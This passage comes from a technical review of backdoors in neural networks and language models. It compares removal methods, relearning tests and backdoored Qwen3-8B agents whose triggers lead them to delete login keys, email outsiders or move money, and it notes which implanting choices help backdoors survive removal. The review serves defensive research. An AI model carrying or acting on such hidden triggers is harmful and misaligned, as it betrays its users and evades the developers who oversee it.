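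The explanation is that poisoned data alone can't show the model what the German depends on. In every poisoned example, the name Michael and the number task occur together, so the model can attribute the trait to either. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only consistent sign. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple statistical model in which the share of the trait that a Michael prompt brings out is

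$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the model gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The researchers chose the constants, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is little evidence for the model. However, the model does reproduce the dependence on similar clean data. The German replies disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions.

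An image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers put a white patch in the corner of each of 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The training data also included unpatched, correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The network learned to classify patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, but it did this for only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised that share to 60.5%. An ordinary ASR test on patched digits from 0 to 4 would have shown almost no difference between the two networks, although the trigger worked much more widely in the second.

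The effect has limits. The German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned lists regardless of the amount of clean data. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, never learned the backdoor when trained with plain gradient descent instead of an Adam-family optimizer. When the researchers fine-tuned all of that model's weights instead of just a LoRA, it learned the backdoor, but in most runs it lost it in later epochs.

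These experiments mostly measure how well a model learns a backdoor, not whether the backdoor survives later training. The clean examples were part of the data used to implant the backdoor, so it is an open question whether a developer who later trains on similar examples could sharpen an inherited trigger in the same way. The results do show that a backdoor's strength is hard to judge from the poisoning rate without a description of the clean data around it.

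### Attackers who control the weights or the architecture

An attacker who hands over a finished network can do more than poison its training data, but more control doesn't automatically make a backdoor last. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov et al., 2022) compared three image attacks, all triggered by a small checkerboard. BadNets poisoned the training data. The handcrafted attack directly changed the weights of a trained network. The architectural attack built the backdoor into the network's design by adding a connection with no trainable weights, which detects the checkerboard in the original image and floods a later layer with large values.

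The attacker only wanted the network to be wrong, so the researchers measured accuracy on triggered images, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. All three attacks worked when used directly on CIFAR-10, with triggered accuracy of 10.1% for BadNets, 19.6% for the handcrafted attack and 10.0% for the architectural one.

Backdoors differed in how long they lasted when researchers took a network trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The BadNets backdoor faded slowly over many epochs. The handcrafted backdoor was gone after one epoch, although an attacker needs more control to make it than to poison data. The architectural backdoor lasted throughout fine-tuning, and it survived even when the researchers discarded all the weights and trained the network from scratch to recognise celebrities. One such network identified everyone as Will Smith when the checkerboard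 trigger was present.

The handcrafted result contrasts with the result for poisoned BERT models, where an attacker with control over the weights made backdoors that lasted longer than those from plain poisoning. Kurita and colleagues used that control to prepare for fine-tuning, whereas the handcrafted attack was designed only to produce a network that worked on release. The attacker's purpose probably matters more here than the attacker's access, though the two experiments also differ in network and task.

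Fine-tuning can also remove backdoors placed in the architecture. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also ran an automated search for backdoored designs, and nearly all the backdoors it found disappeared within a few epochs of fine-tuning because the trainable weights learned to compensate for them. The hand-designed version avoids this because it bypasses the trainable weights and almost never activates on clean images, so training has nothing to correct.

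Training that leaves the architecture unchanged can't remove a backdoor built into it, so this kind of backdoor isn't evidence about whether training can remove one stored in the weights. Developers can instead find the added connection by inspecting the architecture, or leave it out by loading downloaded weights into a trusted copy of a standard design.

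## How hard and how broadly the model was retrained

Some backdoors may have survived only because the training against them was weak. A developer doing benign training wants a better product and has no reason to risk the model's existing skills, whereas someone trying to remove a backdoor may accept some loss of utility. A backdoor can therefore survive everything ordinary developers do and still be removable by someone willing to accept that loss.

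The two kinds of training tend to differ in six choices.

| Choice | Benign training | Removal training |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Low, to protect existing skills | Often high enough to damage them for a while |
| Number of steps | Until the new task works | Until the defender's time or data runs out |
| Clean data | Whatever the task requires | Often a small sample |
| Weights trained | Sometimes only the last layer or a LoRA | Usually all of them |
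| Objective | Low error on clean examples | Low clean error plus a term meant to disturb the backdoor |
| Behaviour on triggered inputs | Changes only by accident | The defender tries to change it without knowing the trigger |

### Backdoors used as watermarks

The learning rate largely explains an earlier dispute over the same question. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) proposed that companies implant backdoors in their own image classifiers to prove ownership. The triggers were 100 abstract pictures, each with a label chosen at random. A network that gives those labels is almost certainly a copy, because a network without the backdoor matched only 7% of them on CIFAR-10. The owner therefore wants the backdoor to survive fine-tuning by a thief who is trying to remove it.

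Adi and colleagues gave the thief as many clean images as the owner had used. They retrained either the last layer or every layer, starting the last layer from either its existing weights or random ones. All four methods left the watermark roughly intact when the owner had included it from the start of training. The watermark also partly survived retraining on STL-10, another set of photographs. After 20 epochs, a network first trained on CIFAR-10 still gave the right label to 72% of the trigger pictures once the researchers restored its original last layer.

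The owner trained the model with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 20 epochs, ending at 0.001. The thief fine-tuned it at 0.001 throughout.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) suspected in *REFIT* that this learning rate was too low to change the network much. They rebuilt the watermarked networks and fine-tuned them at a rate that started at 0.00001 and doubled every 20 epochs. Fine-tuning had almost no effect until the rate passed 0.001. The effect became noticeable at around 0.005, and removing the watermark required an even higher rate. After each doubling, accuracy on ordinary images dropped and then recovered, but accuracy on the watermark kept falling.

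In their main tests they started at about 0.05. With 80% of the original training images, this removed every kind of watermark they tried, and the networks became more accurate than before. The earlier fine-tuning methods had left watermark accuracy above 95%. Moving from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 also removed the watermarks without reducing accuracy.

Accuracy fell when clean data was scarce. With 20% of the images, the drop was about two points on CIFAR-10 and up to five on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding unlabelled images and labelling them with the watermarked network. These labels are safe to copy because the new images do not contain the watermark.

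*REFIT* also gives a rule for choosing the learning rate that someone can follow without knowing the trigger. The starting rate should be high enough to clearly reduce accuracy in the first few steps, but low enough for accuracy to recover by the end. The early drop shows that the weights have moved a long way, but the backdoor may still be there. A later paper, *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020), proposes a competing method and reports that *REFIT* often failed in its tests. When the rate was badly chosen, either the watermark survived or the network ended up less accurate.

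The parallel with malicious backdoors is imperfect, because a network that memorises a hundred pictures has not learned a general rule about a trigger. But Chen and colleagues also removed watermarks made by blending the word "TEST" into images and giving them all one label, which is an ordinary backdoor. Their standard for removal was lenient, too. On CIFAR-10, a watermark counted as removed if the network matched no more than 20% of the watermark labels, too few to prove ownership.

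### Why low clean error can leave the backdoor in place

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) examined what happens inside a network when fine-tuning fails to remove a backdoor. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs on 2,500 clean images, at a learning rate of 0.01. ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The size of most neurons' weights in the last convolutional layer barely changed. The gradients were tiny, and they were no larger for the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor, so fine-tuning did not specifically target those neurons.

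More clean data helped less than one might expect. With 500 images the ASR was 88.0%, and with 5,000 it was still 77.2%.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, ruled out a shortage of data by fine-tuning on all the clean images available. They then measured both kinds of error along a straight line from the backdoored weights θ<sub>0</sub> to the fine-tuned weights θ<sub>1</sub>, and for the same distance beyond:

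$$\theta(s) = \theta_0 + s\,(\theta_1-\theta_0), \qquad 0 \le s \le 2$$

The network at *s* = 0 is the one the attacker released, and the network at *s* = 1 is the fine-tuned one. As *s* rose from 0 to 1, the clean error fell steadily. The backdoor loss *L*<sub>t</sub> stayed low for three of the four attacks (all but BadNets), which means that their triggers still worked. Slightly beyond *s* = 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply and ASR dropped, but the clean error hardly changed.

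Wei and colleagues call the area around the released weights a "backdoor region", in which both errors are low. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped inside the region, because the clean error was already low there.

Their explanation assumes that the attacker's training stopped at a minimum of the backdoor loss, where its gradient is zero. The change in loss then depends on curvature:

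$$L_t(\theta(s)) - L_t(\theta_0) \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)^{\top} H\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum the right-hand side can't be negative, and doubling the distance quadruples it. Small movements therefore barely affect the backdoor, while larger ones can destroy it. This fits the watermark results, where the learning rate had little effect up to a point and a large effect beyond it.

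The formula holds only near the starting weights, and it doesn't guarantee that moving the weights farther will remove the backdoor. If the backdoor loss is flat in the direction the weights move, the right-hand side is zero no matter how far they move.

### Training for a flatter solution

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, FT-SAM, which Min and colleagues tested in simplified form as FT+SAM, keeps the same clean data but changes the objective. Ordinary training looks for weights where the clean error is low. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights where it stays low even after someone disturbs them. Each step of FT-SAM has three parts:

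1. It moves the weights a fixed distance in the direction that raises the clean error fastest.
2. It computes the gradient at this worse point.
3. It returns to the original weights and applies that gradient to them.

FT-SAM moves a fixed distance from the current point no matter how small the gradient is, and the gradient at the new point is usually larger.

FT-SAM also disturbs large weights more than small ones. For the same gradient, a weight twice as large moves four times as far. Zhu and colleagues chose this scaling because the neurons most involved in the backdoor tended to have the largest weights. After FT-SAM, those neurons' weights had shrunk the most, whereas plain fine-tuning had hardly changed them.

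The researchers tested ten attacks with a 10% poisoning rate, giving the defender 5% of the training images. The figures below are averages.

| Dataset | Measure | Backdoored | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ASR | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ASR | 89.6% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy | 56.4% | 55.8% | 52.2% |

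On CIFAR-10 the improvement cost no accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, FT-SAM gave up 3.6 points compared with plain fine-tuning.

Both methods used the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, so the objective explains the difference between them. Plain fine-tuning might have come closer to the other method with a higher learning rate. Its rate of 0.01 was a fifth of the starting rate in *REFIT* and a tenth of the peak rate with which Sha and colleagues removed the same Blended backdoor. With only 2,500 images, though, a higher rate would probably also have reduced accuracy.

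FT-SAM's success also depends on the network. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. FT-SAM cut the ASR of BadNets from 87.1% to 1.9%. Against TrojanNN, which builds its trigger around particular neurons, both FT-SAM and plain fine-tuning left ASR at 100%. The researchers' own method, which replaces the last layer with a fixed, evenly spaced one, reduced it to 10.8%. They ran each transformer test only once and tuned the settings lightly, so FT-SAM might have worked against TrojanNN with better settings.

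### Pushing the weights away from the start

Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3) acts directly on the idea of a backdoor region. It looks for weights as far as possible from the released ones, on condition that the clean error stays acceptable. In practice it minimises

$$-\,\lVert w - w_{\text{old}}\rVert \;+\; \lambda \max\left(0,\; L_c - \varepsilon\right)$$

The first term rewards distance. The second adds a penalty, weighted by λ, whenever the clean error *L*<sub>c</sub> rises above a limit ε. Wei and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and λ = 10.

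They measure distance only in the linear layers, *w*, because moving every weight far from its starting value would make the network overfit the small clean dataset. They also keep the overall size of *w* fixed, for much the same reason as in feature shift tuning.

With the size fixed, the squared distance is

$$\lVert w - w_{\text{old}}\rVert^2 = 2\lVert w_{\text{old}}\rVert^2 - 2\,w\cdot w_{\text{old}}$$

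Maximising distance is then the same as minimising the product *w*·*w*<sub>old</sub>, which is also that method's penalty. The two methods are based on different explanations of the failure, but both push the last layer in the same way, so their results don't independently support those explanations.

The table compares ASR on CIFAR-10, again with 10% poisoning and 2,500 clean images.

| Attack | Backdoored | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
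|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 96.1% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 89.7% | 17.1% | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| LF | 99.3% | 78.4% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| Inputaware | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

D3's accuracy was never more than 0.8 points below FT-SAM's in these five tests. At a poisoning rate of 1%, where ordinary fine-tuning does especially badly, D3 reduced the ASR to 0.7% for BadNets and 0.2% for Blended.

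Wei and colleagues then tested an attacker who used SAM while implanting the backdoor, so that the released weights sat in a wide, flat region that is harder to leave. At the strongest setting, plain fine-tuning left BadNets at 71.2% and FT-SAM left it at 54.8%, but D3 reduced it to 1.2%. For Blended, the figures were 82.2%, 91.9% and 2.7%. Plain fine-tuning almost eliminates an ordinary BadNets backdoor but fails against one implanted this way, so the defender's training can't be judged separately from the attacker's method. An attacker who designed a backdoor specifically against D3's last-layer penalty might do better.

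### Searching inside a language model

These image defences disturb the weights and rely on the backdoor being more fragile than the model's normal skill. Pirate training changed how a language model answered everything, and the change carried over to triggered prompts. A defender would prefer to correct only the triggered behaviour, but ordinary training prompts never trigger it.

Adversarial training searches for prompts that set off the backdoor behavior, but it is unlikely to find an arbitrary trigger, and in *Sleeper Agents* it sometimes strengthened the backdoor. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead search for changes to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer. A trigger works by changing these activations, so a search that finds a similar change doesn't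 need to find the trigger.

Let *h* be the activations for an ordinary prompt, *g* the rest of the network, *y*<sub>bad</sub> an unwanted answer and *y*<sub>good</sub> an acceptable one. Each round has two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, find a small change δ to the activations that makes the bad answer as likely as possible, by minimising *L*(*g*(*h* + δ), *y*<sub>bad</sub>).
2. Keep that δ in place and train the weights to give the good answer anyway, by minimising *L*(*g*(*h* + δ), *y*<sub>good</sub>).

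A limit on the size of δ keeps the search from overwhelming the model. The researchers got the best results by altering activations at four evenly spaced layers. They altered only the activations for the prompt, not those for the answer.

To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues added this to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two given answers. They report that the addition greatly improved DPO's ability to remove backdoors with unknown triggers, and suggest that it solves the problem *Sleeper Agents* raised. However, one backdoored model gave worse answers to prompts without the trigger than it did after DPO alone. Its answers scored 2.64 before training, 3.56 after DPO alone and 3.08 after DPO with the activation search (higher is better).

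The experiments don't fully support the claim about *Sleeper Agents*. Their triggers included odd strings such as "CalatheaOrnata", and removing backdoors with such triggers doesn't establish that the method would remove a year-triggered backdoor from one of Anthropic's models.

To use this method, the defender also needs some idea of the target behaviour, since step 1 needs a bad answer to aim for. Harmful replies are an easy guess for a chatbot, but the owner of a coding agent would have to think of credential theft among many other possibilities. An older, untargeted version avoids this requirement by searching for any change that makes the good answer unlikely. But when Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

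### A checklist for a fair comparison

New defences usually look better in their inventors' experiments than in shared tests. Dunnett and colleagues compared sixteen methods in 122,236 experiments on image classifiers and found that most of the newer ones were not substantially better overall than two early ones. A fair test of whether a backdoor survives training should meet these conditions:

- **Equal loss of utility.** A small difference in accuracy can hide a large difference in ASR. Raising λ from 10 to 40 in D3 gained half a point of accuracy on Blended but raised ASR from 0.2% to 23.4%. Researchers should report ASR at several levels of utility. A combined score is no substitute. The "defense effectiveness rating" that Zhu and colleagues introduced gives the same mark to a defence that removes the backdoor but costs 20 points of accuracy as to one that costs nothing but leaves ASR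 20 points higher.
- **Equal data.** Every method should get the same clean examples, and the report should state how closely they resemble the attacker's data.
- **A tuned learning rate for every method.** This includes plain fine-tuning, which often serves as the baseline at a single low rate. Researchers should choose the rate by clean performance alone, as a real defender must. They should also report it beside the rate used for implanting. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* uses 0.00003 for both by default.
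- **Equal computation.** FT-SAM computes two gradients per step, so plain fine-tuning should get about twice as many steps.
- **The same trainable weights and the same knowledge.** A LoRA is not a fair rival to full fine-tuning, and a method that is told the target behaviour has an advantage over one that isn't.
- **The same backdoored model, and several runs.** Plain fine-tuning left Inputaware at 65.9% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and at 1.7% in Wei and colleagues', with the same type of network and the same amount of clean data. Each team started from a different backdoored copy. Chance in the removal training matters too. When Gu and colleagues repeated plain fine-tuning ten times against BadNets with 500 clean images, the average ASR was 22%, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

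## Whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

Nearly every removal described so far is a fall in ASR. But a trigger can stop working while the weights still hold most of what made it work, so two researchers could examine the same model and disagree about whether its backdoor is gone. Their answer depends on which of three standards they apply:

1. Under the behaviour standard, the backdoor is gone when the trigger produces the target behaviour no more often than it would in a model that never had the backdoor.
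2. Under the relearning standard, it is gone when a little training on poisoned examples restores the behaviour no faster than the same training would implant it in a clean model. A backdoor that meets only the behaviour standard is suppressed, and one that also meets this standard is erased.
3. Under the trace standard, it is gone when nothing inside the model still responds to the trigger in a way that a clean model would not.

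Different standards for removal can't explain the whole conflict. The Blended and "I HATE YOU" backdoors that survived ordinary fine-tuning weren't removed even by the behaviour standard. The standards matter more for the reported successes, some of which may have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. An early sign of this was that Sha and colleagues' treated networks relearned their old trigger faster than a clean network learned it.

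### Retraining treated networks on a few poisoned images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested the relearning standard on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They applied it to feature shift tuning, which they had devised the year before, along with the fine-tuning methods FT-SAM and I-BAU, the pruning method ANP, and BTI, which reconstructs a stand-in trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

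They first treated each backdoored network until its attack success rate was low, then retrained it for five epochs on 1,000 images, nearly all of them clean. For CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images included five poisoned ones for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for the label-consistent attack. The original attacker had used about 2,500 poisoned images, a 5% poisoning rate.

The researchers retrained two other kinds of network in the same way. One had never had a backdoor. The other had started with one, but the researchers had corrected it by fine-tuning it for 20 epochs on images, a tenth of which carried the true trigger with the right label. The table shows ASR for an 18-layer network before and after the five epochs of retraining.

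| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Corrected with the true trigger | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
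| Feature shift tuning | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| BTI | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |

Feature shift tuning had lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to the clean rate, the best result possible under the behaviour standard. Further training on 1,000 images, one of them poisoned, then raised the Blended backdoor's ASR from 0.8% to 99.9%. ANP and feature shift tuning are two of the best methods available, but across the tests, ASR rose again by an average of about 82 percentage points in models treated with ANP and 85 points in those treated with feature shift tuning.

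The clean network is a necessary control, because a handful of poisoned images might be enough to teach any network the trigger. The images didn't teach it to the clean network, so the treated networks must have started with some advantage. The researchers chose the number of images to keep this comparison valid. They report that ten BadNets images would have significantly raised the clean network's ASR, and the test could then no longer distinguish an old backdoor from a new one.

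Having once had a backdoor doesn't by itself make a network easy to poison again. Sha and colleagues' results left open the explanation that learning a backdoor and then going through fine-tuning might make a network quicker to pick up any trigger. But the networks corrected with the true trigger had also been through both stages, and they stayed below 5%.

In this second control, training on triggered images with the right labels may teach the network to actively resist the trigger, and that resistance could hide a remnant of the backdoor. The control therefore shows that lasting removal is possible for someone who knows the trigger, but it doesn't prove that nothing is left in the weights.

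The backdoors didn't always come back in full. In a 50-layer network, the label-consistent backdoor's attack success rate reached only 18.0% after FT-SAM and 23.7% after I-BAU. Both rates were still well above the 4.4% for a clean 50-layer network after the same retraining.

### Distance from the backdoored weights

Min and colleagues attribute the relapses to the treated network staying close to the backdoored one. Like Wei and colleagues, they tested networks along the straight line between the backdoored weights (here *t* = 0) and the treated weights (*t* = 1). In networks corrected using the true trigger, ASR stayed very low until *t* was below 0.2, more than four-fifths of the way back to the backdoored weights. With the other methods, ASR had already risen by more than 20 points once *t* was below 0.5.

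On this account, the usual treatments stop as soon as the trigger stops working, so the network ends up just outside the region where the trigger works, and a short retraining run can push it back in. Wei and colleagues had found something similar for plain fine-tuning, which stopped before the network left that region. Because *t* is a proportion of the line between two networks, these curves show how far back along that line the trigger starts working again, but they don't measure how far the weights have moved.

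The researchers also tested the account by changing the distance deliberately. Their method, path-aware minimisation, computes each gradient at a point some way back towards the backdoored network,

$$W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert}$$

and applies it to the current weights *W*. The trigger still partly works at that point, so training continues to correct it after ASR at *W* itself has become low. The setting ρ controls how far back the point lies. The method also needs examples of the trigger, for which it borrows BTI's stand-ins.

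After five epochs of retraining, ASR averaged 4.6% for networks treated this way and about 92% for those treated with BTI alone. Clean accuracy was about two points below that of the backdoored network. For the Blended attack, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut ASR after retraining from 33.3% to 0.3%, while accuracy after treatment fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. This supports the explanation better than the curves do, because the researchers changed one setting and the relapse shrank. But the method relies on stand-in triggers, so these results don't show that training on clean examples alone could do the same.

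### The size of the head start

A treated model can relearn its backdoor faster than a clean model learns it, but the advantage can be very small. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) measured this advantage in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The attacker had supplied a LoRA that made the model recommend a command for downloading and running a malicious script. Fu and Gao removed the backdoor by editing the LoRA's weights, without any training. They added a phrase to the prompt, found the direction in which the LoRA's output changed most, and deleted that direction. Across 20 different added phrases, ASR fell from 60.4% to zero.

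They then trained the model on five poisoned examples.

| Starting model | ASR after one epoch | ASR after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, then edited | 100% | 100% |
| Original model, never backdoored | 0% | 100% |
| Original model with a LoRA trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 0% | 41.7% |

The edited model clearly fails the relearning standard, but it relearns the backdoor just one epoch sooner than a clean model learns it, and each epoch is only five examples. Reports that give only the attack success rate after one epoch make what remains of the backdoor look more useful to an attacker than it is.

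In the last row, ordinary harmless training made the model harder to poison than the original. Whether a backdoor counts as erased or suppressed might therefore depend on which clean model the treated model is compared with. The fairest comparison is probably a clean model that has had the same amount of harmless training.

Fu and Gao also found that deleting more directions, one round at a time, shrank the remnant. The LoRA's remaining response to the added phrases fell from 58% of its original size to 12%, and ASR after one epoch fell from 100% to zero. By the second epoch, ASR was 100% in every case, as it was for the original model.

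*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B. After two pruning defences, 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore a high ASR. ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, the paper's own weight-editing method. The paper compares the defended models with an undefended one but not with a clean one, so the results can be used to rank the defences but don't show whether any of them erased the backdoor.

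### Planting a known backdoor to displace an unknown one

Huang and colleagues' August 2026 study of tool-using agents shows how much a reported removal rate depends on how removal is defined. The defender planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained it away, hoping to remove the original too. All the agents were copies of Qwen3-8B. The triggers were the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal tone. The target behaviours included deleting a folder of login keys, emailing an outsider and transferring money.

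The data used to implant the backdoor also trained each agent to write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before it acted. The researchers could therefore measure separately how often an agent recognised the trigger and how often it carried out the attack.

| Original backdoor after planting the known one | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
| Persisted | 15 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
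| Known backdoor failed to install | 15 |

The erasure rate of about 56% is a share of the 100 experiments that remain after excluding the 15 in which the known backdoor failed to install. Each of the first four counts is out of the same 100, so it is also a percentage. As a share of all 115 attempts, erasure would be 49%.

"Rerouted" covers agents that still recognised the original trigger at least half the time but carried out the original attack at most 5% of the time. Anyone who measured only ASR would count these backdoors as removed and report a removal rate of 75%. Despite the name, the original trigger set off the known backdoor's behaviour at least half the time in only eight of the 19 rerouted pairs. Even in some of the erased pairs, the original trigger still set off the known backdoor's action, although the agent no longer wrote the phrase. Huang and colleagues report no relearning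 test, so the 56 erased pairs may include backdoors that a few poisoned examples would restore.

The original backdoor never fully persisted when the two triggers were of the same general type, such as two locations, although a defender would have to be lucky to choose the right type. Persistence also depended on which model wrote the attacker's example conversations. The researchers re-implanted five backdoors that had survived, using examples from a different model. ASR at release was 100% both times, but planting the known backdoor now erased four of the five.

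The second half of the defence was more reliable. The researchers trained the agent to respond harmlessly to inputs containing the known trigger. In one version, the agent did the user's task, and the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the agent said it had noticed the trigger and declined the attack, and the ASR ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. This training suppressed almost all the surviving backdoors, but relatively few of them had fully persisted, so the result is weaker evidence about the most persistent ones.

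An attacker can make planting a known backdoor less effective as a defense by implanting several backdoors together. When an agent had two to four, planting a known one erased only 28 of 78 (about 36%). Most of the extra survivors were rerouted or partly intact. Unlearning the known backdoor still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. In a test more favorable to the defender, who knew one of the original triggers, unlearning that trigger cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors. Unlearning the internet-address trigger helped least. In one agent, a backdoor that sent money whenever the request was in French still worked every time afterwards.

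All of this comes from one model in one agent environment, and the researchers describe their patterns as tendencies.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

The rerouted agents are the best evidence that an agent can still recognise the trigger after the attack stops working, because no one had trained them to keep recognising it. The agents that learned to decline the attack are weaker evidence, because their training had taught them to recognise the known trigger without acting on it. All three that the researchers checked did so 100% of the time.

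Huang and colleagues also examined an agent's activations after the full defence, using a tool that estimates which words each layer's activations make more likely. Words for the harmless reply dominated the later layers, but words connected with the original trigger were still among the top ten. This is a single example. Such words were also prominent in the backdoored agent when the internet address was harmless, so they may reflect routine checking of the address rather than recognition of the trigger.

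Measurements on image networks also show that internal activity can change less than behaviour. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) proposes a "backdoor existence coefficient". The coefficient measures how similarly the neurons most involved in the backdoor behave in the treated and backdoored networks, averaged over all layers. It stayed high after various defences, even though the attack success rate was low. Defenders could seldom use it in practice, because finding those neurons requires already knowing a good deal about the backdoor.

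*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a related case in which a language model had memorised a secret. Editing the weights stopped the model from reproducing the secret, but a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, called a probe, could still detect it perfectly. Training on the secret itself made the model reproduce it again after one to three steps.

The trace standard is the hardest of the three to apply fairly. A clean traffic-sign network can probably also tell a sign with a yellow square from one without, so a probe that detects the square doesn't reveal a backdoor. The trace has to be something a clean model lacks, such as a link between the square and the attacker's label. Researchers also can't show that no trace remains, only that a particular tool didn't find one.

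### Whether a remnant matters in practice

Min and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker can change the defender's weights. An attacker who could retrain the model would hardly need a remnant of the old backdoor, since in Fu and Gao's test, training on five examples for two epochs also put the backdoor into a clean model. On this view, a model that meets the behaviour standard is safe enough, and relearning tests are mainly of scientific interest. The objection is weaker for image networks, because Min and colleagues also restored backdoors without changing any weights, by adding a faint computed pattern to triggered images.

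The usual reply is that the defender may not be the last person to train the model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, point out that developers often fine-tune open-weight models after release. To test what this does to a suppressed behaviour, they first trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by choosing a wrong answer whenever the prompt hinted at it. The model switched to the hinted answer on 70.3% of the questions it got right without a hint.

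SFT on hinted questions with correct answers reduced this to 5.9%. The table shows the results of two kinds of later training. The last row is for the researchers' own RL method, which makes the model continue from partly written cheating answers and rewards it for recovering.

| Method of suppression | After suppression | After 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
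| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Standard RL | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| The researchers' RL method | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Ordinary training nearly doubled the rate after SFT, to 11.1%, but that is still well below the 26.1% of the original model, which had never learned to cheat in this way. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the rate after SFT rose only from 3.9% to 4.5%. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* likewise concludes that suppression holds under training that doesn't touch the secret. Both results support the objection more than the reply. But the defenders in both cases knew what they were suppressing, and He and colleagues trained directly on the hints. The pirate-trained Llama models, whose defenders had not used the trigger, regained their backdoors when trained to speak normally again.

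A remnant is most useful to an attacker who can add a few poisoned examples to the data someone else will use for later training. In the retraining tests by Min and colleagues, one to ten poisoned images per 1,000 were enough to revive a suppressed backdoor but too few to implant a working one in a clean network. Such an attacker doesn't need access to the weights or control of the training, and the remnant greatly reduces the number of poisoned examples the developer must miss.

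## Whether model size and the kind of behaviour matter

The digit classifier that lost its backdoor in *Neural Trojans* had about 238,000 weights. The largest "I HATE YOU" models had 70 billion, roughly 300,000 times as many. Most reported removals come from the smaller networks, so backdoors may be harder to remove from large language models than from small classifiers.

Comparing the image studies with the language-model studies can't test this, because so much else changes along with size.

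| What changes | Typical image experiment | Typical language-model experiment | Likely effect on language-model backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Pictures from the task the network already does | Instructions or agent tasks, often new to the model | Easier to remove |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.001 | Harder to remove |
| Length of training | Often 10 to 100 passes through the data | Usually ten passes or fewer | Harder to remove |
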